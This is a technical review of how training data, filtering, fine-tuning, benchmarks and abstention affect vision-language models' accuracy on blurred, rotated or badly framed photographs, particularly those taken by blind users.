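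| Training collection | Image-text pairs | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection for CLIP | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1% | 60.3% |
| DataComp pool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| DataComp-1B, filtered from that pool | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% |
| DFN-2B | about 2 billion | 81.4% | 68.8% |

The size of a collection clearly doesn't determine accuracy here. The unfiltered pool is nine times as large as DataComp-1B, but the model trained on it scored about 7 points lower on both measures. A model trained on a version of LAION with 400 million pairs scored 72.8% on ImageNet, only 0.3 points below the LAION-2B model. The gap between the two accuracy columns is smallest for the model trained on OpenAI's collection, which has the fewest images.

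Filtering raised accuracy on the shifted tests mostly by making the model better in general. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted tests hardly changed, from 11.1 points with the unfiltered pool to 11.3 points with DataComp-1B, the filtered set.

A comparison between two of the filters bears more directly on the critics' argument. One kept images that looked similar to ImageNet's training photographs, and the other kept images whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet category, whatever they looked like. In runs with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, models trained on images selected by appearance scored 57.2% on ImageNet and 45.4% on the shifted tests, while models trained on images selected by caption scored 56.1% and 46.5%. Selecting by appearance was therefore about a point better on ImageNet and about a point worse on the shifted tests, which is a small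 difference but in the direction the critics would expect.

### Do quality filters remove flawed photographs?

Makers of web-scale datasets commonly filter them with CLIP, which scores how well each image matches its caption. They drop image-caption pairs that score below a threshold. Gadre and colleagues got the best results from this method by keeping about the top 30%.

This kind of filter probably removes some flawed photographs. CLIP recognises objects less reliably when a picture is rotated or obstructed, so it may give a correct caption a low score. Other filters would let such pictures through. For example, DataComp's basic rules require an image's shorter side to exceed 200 pixels and its longer side to be less than three times the shorter. A badly blurred phone photograph easily meets both requirements.

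LAION-Aesthetics uses a model that predicts how attractive people would find an image. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's predictions were based mainly on scores from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The top 25 websites supply 36% of the images that score at least 4.5. For images that score at least 6.5, the top 25 supply about 52%, and the sites that were not in the first group are mostly places where artists and photographers show or sell their work.

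According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), low scores go to colourless images and those with a lot of text, and high scores go to professional-looking photographs and paintings. A blind user's close-up of the ingredients on a packet might therefore score low even when it is sharp. However, developers have used this filter mainly for models that generate images, such as Stable Diffusion, so it may have had little effect on models that describe images.

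No published study appears to have measured how many blurred, dark or badly framed photographs these filters remove, or how removing them affects robustness. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audits what a CLIP filter excludes, but by demographic group rather than by photo quality. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) comes closer, finding that a stricter threshold leaves a narrower range of images and that models trained with a looser one perform better when some categories are much rarer than others. That is a different kind of robustness, but the same narrowing could plausibly affect flawed photographs.

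Filter designers have little reason to notice such a loss. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) still compares filters by their average score on the standard ImageNet shifts, and among those only ObjectNet deliberately varies how people took the photographs. A simple check would be to run the common filters on VizWiz photographs, paired with their crowdworkers' captions, and compare how many of the clean and flawed photographs pass.

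### Have web-trained models already seen blur?

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression damage. If so, ImageNet-C no longer tests whether a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar flaws, and may only test how well it has learned the ones in its training images.

They give three pieces of evidence. Searching LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up similar-looking images. Many recent models score about equally well on ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on LAION-C, a new test with six artificial distortions. Finally, they measured the distance between collections by comparing the features that a CLIP model extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

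The searches show that such images exist in LAION but not how common they are, so they can't establish a shortage. The difference in difficulty is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues set the distortion strengths so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would be reduced to guessing at the top level. LAION-C would therefore be hard even if its distortions were familiar. Part of the distance of 40 presumably reflects the difference in subjects between ImageNet and LAION.

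*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) also provides evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. The researchers removed images from CLIP's training data if they resembled the shifted tests more closely than ImageNet's images did. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar ability. Removing blurred photographs instead would test the critics' claim much more directly.

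Even if LAION contains millions of blurred photographs, a model may learn little from them about reading labels. A model that learns from captions can connect a blurred label with its words only if the caption includes those words, and a caption like "my breakfast" doesn't.

LAION-C also repeats the retraining test on a large web-trained model, a vision transformer trained on LAION-2B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 336,000 images with the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on pictures redrawn as bent vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on pictures covered with small patches of other images. Accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. So a web-scale model can still fail on an unfamiliar distortion and then learn to handle much of it from examples.

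### Size and architecture

The LAION-C scores show how easily a comparison of training collections can mislead.

| Model or observer | Main training images | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| Huge vision transformer (ViT-H) | LAION | 57.3% |
| Best of 19 people | | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 54.1% |
| Base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches | Full ImageNet | 47.1% |
| Average of 19 people | | 47.0% |
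| Base vision transformer with 32-pixel patches | LAION | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 19.9% |

The gap between the huge transformer and ResNet-50 is not enough to show that LAION makes models much more robust. The two transformers trained on LAION differ by 21 points, and the smaller one does worse than a transformer trained on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet. The ImageNet transformer also cuts images into finer patches and was trained with stronger data augmentation, and either difference could have a larger effect than the choice of image collection.

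Equal drops in score can also mislead. Erol compared two VLMs and found that mild blur lowered each one's score by 3 points, but only the larger model ran in compressed form. Its size may have made it more robust to blur, and compression may have cancelled that benefit.

The same problem affects the comparison of classifiers in SNAP. Fang et al. and Gadre et al. avoid much of it by fixing the architecture and training procedure. Their experiments are the best evidence that the choice of images matters, but none varies how people took the photographs while keeping the subjects the same.

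### When the camera goes with the object

The camera traces that Ramos and colleagues found suggest a link between how people take or process photographs and what the photographs show. This is a different problem from the usual complaint that image collections lack some kinds of photograph.

Ramos and colleagues studied 47 encoders, the parts of vision models that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Some were trained with ImageNet's labels, some on images alone, and some on image-text pairs using CLIP's method or a closely related one. A simple classifier could often tell from these numbers how someone had processed a picture, even though the differences are often too slight for people to see. With the best image-text encoders, it picked the correct JPEG compression setting out of six more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

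To test whether such traces affect recognition, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photo and had to find the other photo of the same subject among photos of different things. Every encoder did worse when the photos of different things came from the same type of camera as the photo it was given. The image-text encoders had the largest drops, and one fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

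As an invented example of how this happens, suppose an encoder gives two photographs of mugs a similarity of 0.70, gives a mug and a bowl 0.66, and adds 0.05 whenever both photographs come from a phone. A phone photograph of a mug then scores higher with a phone photograph of a bowl (0.71) than with an older camera's photograph of a mug (0.70).

In another experiment, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of the most similar reference pictures, and controlled how both were processed. When no reference picture was processed the same way as the test picture, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Accuracy changed much more when only the reference pictures from the correct category, or only those from the wrong categories, were processed the same way as the test picture, especially with JPEG compression.

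This refines the critics' argument. Test pictures processed in a way that no reference picture had been caused little trouble, but a link between processing and category caused a lot. However, the changes were mild, and the experiment varied the reference pictures rather than the encoders' training images. The retraining experiments showed that severe blur can still do great harm when it is missing from the training set.

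Encoders that learned from images alone were the least affected. Their training, unlike CLIP's, usually includes heavy data augmentation, such as random changes to colour and sharpness. To test whether this explains the difference, Ramos and colleagues trained the same image-text model on YFCC-15M with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. The augmentation greatly reduced the traces of processing and their influence on recognition. Traces of the camera and its settings also tended to shrink, but less and not as consistently.

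This is much stronger evidence for the role of augmentation than the comparison between the 47 encoders, because the architecture, objective and photographs stayed the same. But augmentation can't be the full explanation. SigLIP, another image-text encoder, shows weaker traces of JPEG compression even though it was trained without heavy augmentation. Some of the ordinary classifiers, mainly those with the ConvNeXt architecture, also retained strong traces.

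Adding flawed photographs to a training collection could also do harm, by leading a model to associate blur with certain objects. Photographs taken by blind people mostly show things like tins, bottles and packets. If thousands of these were added to a collection in which the dogs, cars and buildings were all sharp, blur would become a clue that a picture shows household goods. A model might then get better at recognising blurred tins but worse at recognising blurred dogs. To prevent this, the collection would need both clean and flawed photographs of each kind of object.

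## Proposals to build quality variation into data

Garg and colleagues want dataset makers to plan for flawed photographs from the start, so that developers don't have to repair a finished model. The best VLMs identified nearly every product in clean photographs, which suggests they know the products but struggle to recognise them when a picture is blurred, cut off or tilted. Garg and colleagues did not train a model to test their proposal.

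Their detailed suggestions concern post-training, a later stage than "from the start" implies, in which developers fine-tune a model that has already learned from web-scale data. Flawed photographs from blind users are easier to add at this stage. VizWiz has about 39,000 captioned photographs, which would make up only 0.004% of a collection of a billion. To raise the share of flawed photographs in a collection that large, developers would have to loosen the automatic filters or gather far more photographs. In fine-tuning, a much smaller number can make a difference, as the 1,000 recaptured photographs did for ResNet-50.

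### Training on blind people's photographs

In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measured what VizWiz adds as training data. They collected five captions for each photograph and tested three captioning models. They trained each model on COCO alone, on 23,431 VizWiz photographs alone, or on COCO and then VizWiz. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a model's wording matches captions that people wrote, not the percentage of captions that are correct.

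| Captioning model | COCO only | VizWiz only | COCO, then VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 18.9 | 49.7 | 48.2 |
| SGAE | 20.2 | 52.4 | 61.2 |
| AoANet | 19.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 |

Training on blind people's photographs more than doubled every score. But VizWiz differs from COCO in subject and wording as well as in quality. Only 54.4% of the 3,000 most common words in VizWiz captions are among the 3,000 most common in COCO captions. The VizWiz workers also had instructions to describe whatever might matter to a blind person.

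The models may have gained much of their score by learning common patterns in the captions. All three did better on photographs that contain text than on the rest, although none had a component for reading text. Gurari and colleagues suggest that captions of packaging follow a few easily learned patterns, such as "a box of ... on ...". Training one model only on the clean VizWiz photographs and another on an equally large mixture of clean and flawed ones would show how much the flawed photographs themselves contribute.

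Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues take results like these as confirmation that training first on mostly clean images doesn't work for blind users' photographs (*Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment*, 2023). The table only partly supports this, since starting with COCO slightly lowered the final scores of two models but raised SGAE's by almost 9 points. Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, who won the 2020 VizWiz captioning competition, instead blame the limited data and contexts in the usual datasets (*Image Captioning as an Assistive Technology*, 2020).

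ORBIT's makers intended it for a different use, a recogniser that blind people teach by filming their own things. The closest result comes from Massiceti and colleagues, who found that CLIP became much more accurate with five example images of each object. Those images show the model both the objects it must recognise and the way the user films, so the result doesn't isolate the value of quality variation either.

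### Labels and privacy

Simple captions are cheap. Chiu and colleagues paid workers 13.2 cents per caption, so five captions for each of 39,181 photographs cost about $26,000. They spent $3,829 of this, and workers spent 379 hours, on photographs whose content people could not recognise. They propose software that would remove such photographs before workers see them. This would save money, but the photographs removed by mistake would probably be difficult ones that people could still have recognised, which are some of the most useful for training.

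Labels that give the exact product, brand and variety take much more work to produce. Four researchers spent over three months reviewing and labelling the flawed photographs for Garg and colleagues, and ended up with 1,130 usable ones. They still could not reliably record ingredients or expiry dates, which blind users also want. A VLM would write the labels faster, but it would probably pass on the mistakes that the new data should correct.

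Privacy limits what a dataset can contain. A person who can't see the background may photograph a face or a letter by accident. Yu and colleagues, who could not find out whether the photographers had given consent, report that VizWiz's makers removed pictures of faces. Gurari and colleagues also left out images that had been altered to hide private content. These steps protect people but may leave too few pictures of things such as prescriptions. More than half of the respondents to the 2025 survey said they used only AI tools, not human helpers, when privacy mattered most. They may be least willing to donate the photographs they take in those situations.

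### How captions can teach a model to guess

For 6.7% of the VizWiz photographs, three or four of the five workers marked the picture as too poor to caption. Gurari and colleagues dropped these responses and trained the models on the one or two captions that remained. The models therefore learned to caption pictures that most workers had rejected, and their training data had no examples of declining to caption one.

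*Towards Adaptable and Interactive Image Captioning with Data Augmentation and Episodic Memory* (2023) similarly excludes 2,146 images from training so that its model won't produce the message about severe quality problems, but keeps such images in the test set. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is fluent captions. For an app that reads medicine labels, the workers' refusals are useful training data because they show when the right answer is that the image can't be read.

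### Pairs of clean and flawed images

Garg and colleagues suggest using software to add increasing amounts of blur or other flaws to clean product photographs, then fine-tuning a VLM on the results. This avoids most of the labelling work, because a sharp photograph of a soup tin and its blurred copy can share a label. Since each object appears with and without the flaw, the model also can't learn to associate blur with household goods. Garg and colleagues add that researchers should still test such models on photographs from real users.

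They cite two methods of quality-agnostic learning, which trains a model to give the same answer whatever the quality of the image. Kim, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Quality-Agnostic Image Recognition via Invertible Decoder*, first train a network to classify clean images. They choose a design that can also run backwards, turning its internal features into a picture. They then freeze this reversed network, the decoder, and use it to train a new classifier on clean and corrupted images. The quantity to minimise is

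L(x̃, y) + λ · ‖x − D(f(x̃))‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̃ is the version the classifier receives, y is the label, f(x̃) is the classifier's features and D is the decoder. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second, weighted by λ, measures the difference between the clean image and the image the decoder reconstructs from the features. If x̃ is a blurred image of a cup, the second term is small only when the decoder can reconstruct the sharp image, so the classifier learns to represent both images similarly.

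The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, with the mean corruption error (mCE) in brackets. A lower mCE is better.

| Network | Clean images only | Clean and corrupted images | Clean and corrupted images, with the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.33% (87.10) | 67.88% (63.66) | 68.42% (61.66) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.28% (78.20) | 74.88% (52.35) | 75.30% (50.60) |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.64% (69.84) | 79.55% (43.38) | 79.84% (42.50) |

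Most of the benefit came from training on the corrupted images, which lowered ResNet-50's mCE by about 26. The decoder lowered it by less than 2 more. These conditions are favourable because the networks were tested on the same 15 corruptions they trained on.

The corrupted images reduced accuracy on clean photographs by 2.5 points for ResNet-18, 1.4 for ResNet-50 and only 0.1 for ResNeXt-101. Kim and colleagues think the smaller networks didn't have enough capacity to learn both kinds of image from scratch. When they applied their method to a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images, its clean accuracy rose to 76.74%, slightly above the original. So the loss on clean photographs is avoidable, and may be small for current models, which are far larger.

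Kim and colleagues also tested the approach on real low-resolution face photographs. A network trained only on full-size faces ranked the right person first 24.5% of the time. Adding software-shrunk faces to the training images raised this to 33.0%, and the decoder raised it to 35.5%. Training on simulated flaws can thus help with real ones, at least for a flaw as easy to imitate as low resolution.

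### Computed flaws in VizWiz captions

Yu and colleagues applied a similar idea to AoANet, one of the captioning models. They copied each VizWiz training photograph and used software to add a random flaw to the copy, choosing each type of flaw about as often as it occurs in VizWiz. They then trained two linked versions of the model, one on the originals and one on the altered copies. An extra training term rewarded the two versions for predicting the same words.

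CIDEr rose from 60.5 to 62.6. On validation photographs that only one or two workers were willing to caption, it rose from 37.1 to 37.7, or to 40.0 without the extra term. Other scores for these hardest photographs barely changed or fell slightly. One likely reason for the small gains is that many of the original training photographs already had real flaws.

This method can also teach the model to guess, because the altered copies kept the original captions. The software could crop up to 20% from each side, leaving as little as 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the picture. If the crop removed the brand name, the model was still trained to write it. Shortening the caption to match the cropped picture would avoid this but bring back some of the labelling cost.

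The new model's confidence nevertheless became a better guide to its accuracy. On the hardest photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 44%. The original model described a bottle of Fairy washing-up liquid as green tea, with a confidence of 0.48. The new one called it a can of Mountain Dew, with a confidence of 0.31. Both captions are dangerous, but an app that withholds captions with confidence below 0.4 would have withheld only the second.

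### Which flaws to include

There is little evidence on which mix is best. Yu and colleagues tried several mixes and got very similar results. *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a network trained on both noise and blur made many more errors than networks trained on only one. Dodge and Karam found almost no such increase in errors.

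Garg and colleagues suggest choosing the flaw that most reduced each model's odds of a correct caption, which means rotated pairs for Molmo and blurred pairs for Llama. How common a flaw is also matters. Rotation alone lowered Molmo's score by 52 points, compared with 37 for bad framing alone, but 770 of the flawed photographs were badly framed and only 408 were rotated. Bad framing may therefore cause more of Molmo's errors overall.

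Rotation could still be the better place to start, because software can rotate an annotated photograph very easily and the whole label stays in the picture. If part of a label is outside the frame, training cannot make up for the missing part.

### Training a VLM on degraded documents

In *RobustVisRAG*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing these ideas on a VLM. Their system searches a collection of document images and answers a question about what it finds. They made training pairs by adding synthetic blur, noise and other flaws to documents. For a separate test on real flaws, they printed documents and photographed them with different camera settings and partly blocked light. The flaws in these photographs included blur, darkness, shadows, low resolution and damaged paper, but not bad framing or rotation.

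Their method adds a part to the image encoder that collects information about a document's flaw, and trains the rest of the encoder to give the flawed document the same features as its clean version. For question answering, the method trains only the image encoder and keeps the language model frozen, as Garg and colleagues recommend. The table shows how often the VLM answered correctly when it had the right document.

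| Training | Clean documents | Computed flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean and degraded documents | 65.9% | 53.2% | 62.5% |
| RobustVisRAG | 67.3% | 57.9% | 69.0% |

The real photographs show a different selection of documents, so the first row doesn't mean that real flaws did almost no harm. Comparisons within a column are more useful. Ordinary fine-tuning on the degraded documents didn't improve results on real flaws, while RobustVisRAG improved them by 6.3 points. This suggests that adding flawed images to a training set may not be enough, and that how the model learns from them also matters.

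Matching flawed documents to clean ones seems to matter most. In a test of the whole system, including the search, the full method raised accuracy on real flaws from 43.0% to 55.4%, but only to 45.7% without the matching.

RobustVisRAG also gained 4 points on clean documents, so some of its improvement is probably not specific to flaws. Training it with pairs of identical clean documents would show how much. The result is still encouraging for blind users, whose questions often depend on reading, because the model improved on real photographs after training only on synthetic flaws.

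### Benchmarks that report accuracy by flaw

A benchmark usually gives one overall score, which depends on how many of its photographs are flawed:

score = (1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · flawed accuracy

Here p is the share of flawed photographs. GPT-4.1 was right on 98.5% of the clean product photographs and 74.9% of the flawed ones. If 5% of the test photographs are flawed, its score is

0.95 × 98.5 + 0.05 × 74.9 ≈ 97.3%

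If 61% are flawed, as in the dataset of Garg and colleagues, the score is

0.39 × 98.5 + 0.61 × 74.9 ≈ 84.1%

The model is the same in both cases. The mix can even change which model comes out ahead:

| Model | Score with 5% flawed | Score with 61% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| Molmo 72B | 84.3% | 55.9% |

Molmo scores slightly higher than Llama on the mostly clean test and much lower on the other. Their order changes when about 8% of the photographs are flawed. Molmo's small lead on clean photographs could be chance, but a developer who saw only the first column would have no reason to choose Llama for blind users.

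No single mix of clean and flawed photographs is correct for every use. In VizWiz as a whole, 51.6% of the photographs lack the "no flaws" label, but that figure depends on how many workers must agree. The 61% results from how Garg and colleagues selected their photographs. Benchmark creators should therefore report their mix, and preferably separate scores for clean photographs and for each common flaw, so that readers can calculate the score for their own mix.

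Scoring each flaw or combination of flaws separately requires enough photographs in each group. The product test has 55 photographs whose only flaw is rotation. For a model that is right 75% of the time, a score based on 55 photographs has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 290 photographs per group.

Benchmarks could also grade how severe each flaw is. Garg and colleagues recorded only whether a flaw was present, because a photograph that five workers call blurred isn't necessarily blurrier than one that only two call blurred. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* grades degraded images by how many models still get them right, or still give the same answer as for the original. But a benchmark shouldn't use these grades to define which images are flawed, because it would then be true by definition that models fail on flawed images.

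A benchmark for blind users should also include some photographs whose contents nobody can identify, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Garg and colleagues left such photographs out. They also instructed the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. This made the captions easy to compare, but the test can't measure how often the models would have warned the user.

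### Guidance while taking the photograph

One alternative to new training data is to help people take better photographs. In *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures*, Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2023) collected 2.7 million ratings of nearly 40,000 VizWiz photographs and used them to train a model that detects noise, overexposure, underexposure and two kinds of blur. Their prototype phone app tells the user what is wrong with a picture and how to fix it.

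The app doesn't deal with framing, the most common flaw in VizWiz, or with rotation. Mandal and colleagues left these for later because running such large human studies on both kinds of problem at once would have been too difficult. Guidance also depends on judging whether a picture is good enough for its purpose. When Chiu and colleagues tried five existing quality measures on VizWiz, the scores of recognisable and unrecognisable photographs overlapped heavily. An app that relied on such scores would ask people to retake usable photographs and accept useless ones.

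Even good advice is harder for some people to follow. Respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey described having to control their breathing to keep the camera steady, or lacking the dexterity to turn it as needed. They wanted better guidance, but Garg and colleagues conclude that improving the models should come first.

### Restoring the image

Restoring images requires nothing from the user. The deblurring software that Xing and colleagues tried recovered more than half of the performance one VLM lost to motion blur, but none of what it lost to defocus. Chen and colleagues had less success with restoring documents first, which raised their original system's accuracy on synthetic flaws by only 0.3 points and lowered it on real ones from 43.0% to 40.4%.

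*Visual Recognition Driven Image Restoration for Multiple Degradation With Intrinsic Semantics* (2023) points out that a restored picture can look better to people without being easier for a model to recognise. Restoration software may smooth away a faint letter or sharpen it into the wrong one.

For badly framed photographs, Garg and colleagues suggest inpainting, in which software fills in the missing part of a picture. The software would have to guess what was there, just as the VLMs guessed the wrong brand from the word "Zero" on a blue box of Sprite. They propose producing several possible versions and captioning each one. If one caption names Sprite and another names Pepsi, the app could treat the disagreement as a reason not to name a brand.

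### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer can avoid a dangerous mistake that a blind user might not catch. Garg and colleagues cite a study in which blind participants noticed only half of the errors that an app made in recognising common foods, even after several attempts. But Gurari and colleagues cite earlier research in which many blind people preferred an inaccurate description to none. The right threshold for declining probably depends on the task, since a wrong guess about medication matters more than one about a tin of soup.

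Telling a model to decline when it is unsure doesn't work reliably. In a study of questions about similar photographs, the best prompt reached an accuracy of only 0.78. Other methods have the model answer several times or check its own answer, and withhold the answer if the results conflict. These methods detect uncertainty, but they miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

Garg and colleagues prefer partial abstention, in which the model gives only the details it is confident about. Llama, for example, identified the brand of a can of kidney beans but got the contents wrong. It could instead have answered "a Great Value can, contents unclear". The user would know what was missing and could take another photograph or ask someone. Partial abstention is harder to build than full abstention, because the model has to estimate its confidence in each detail separately.

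### Who bears the burden

| Approach | Who does most of the extra work | What it asks of the blind user |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting users' photographs | Photographers and labellers | Sharing pictures that may be private |
| Computed flaws and paired training | Developers | Nothing extra |
| Reporting accuracy by flaw | Benchmark makers | Nothing extra, unless they need new photographs |
| Guidance | The user, after developers build the app | Time, steadiness and repeated attempts |
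| Restoration | Developers | Trust in details that software may have invented |
| Declining to answer | Developers, then the user | Another photograph or help from someone else |

Paired training requires the least from blind people, but someone still has to check the result on their real photographs. Collecting photographs requires a few people to give up some privacy for the benefit of many, so clear consent is especially important. Guidance and refusals burden people every time they use the app, especially those who find it hardest to take another photograph.

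When part of the label is outside the frame, some of this work is unavoidable. A refusal is then more useful if it tells the user what to correct, for example "The left side of the label is cut off" rather than "image unclear".
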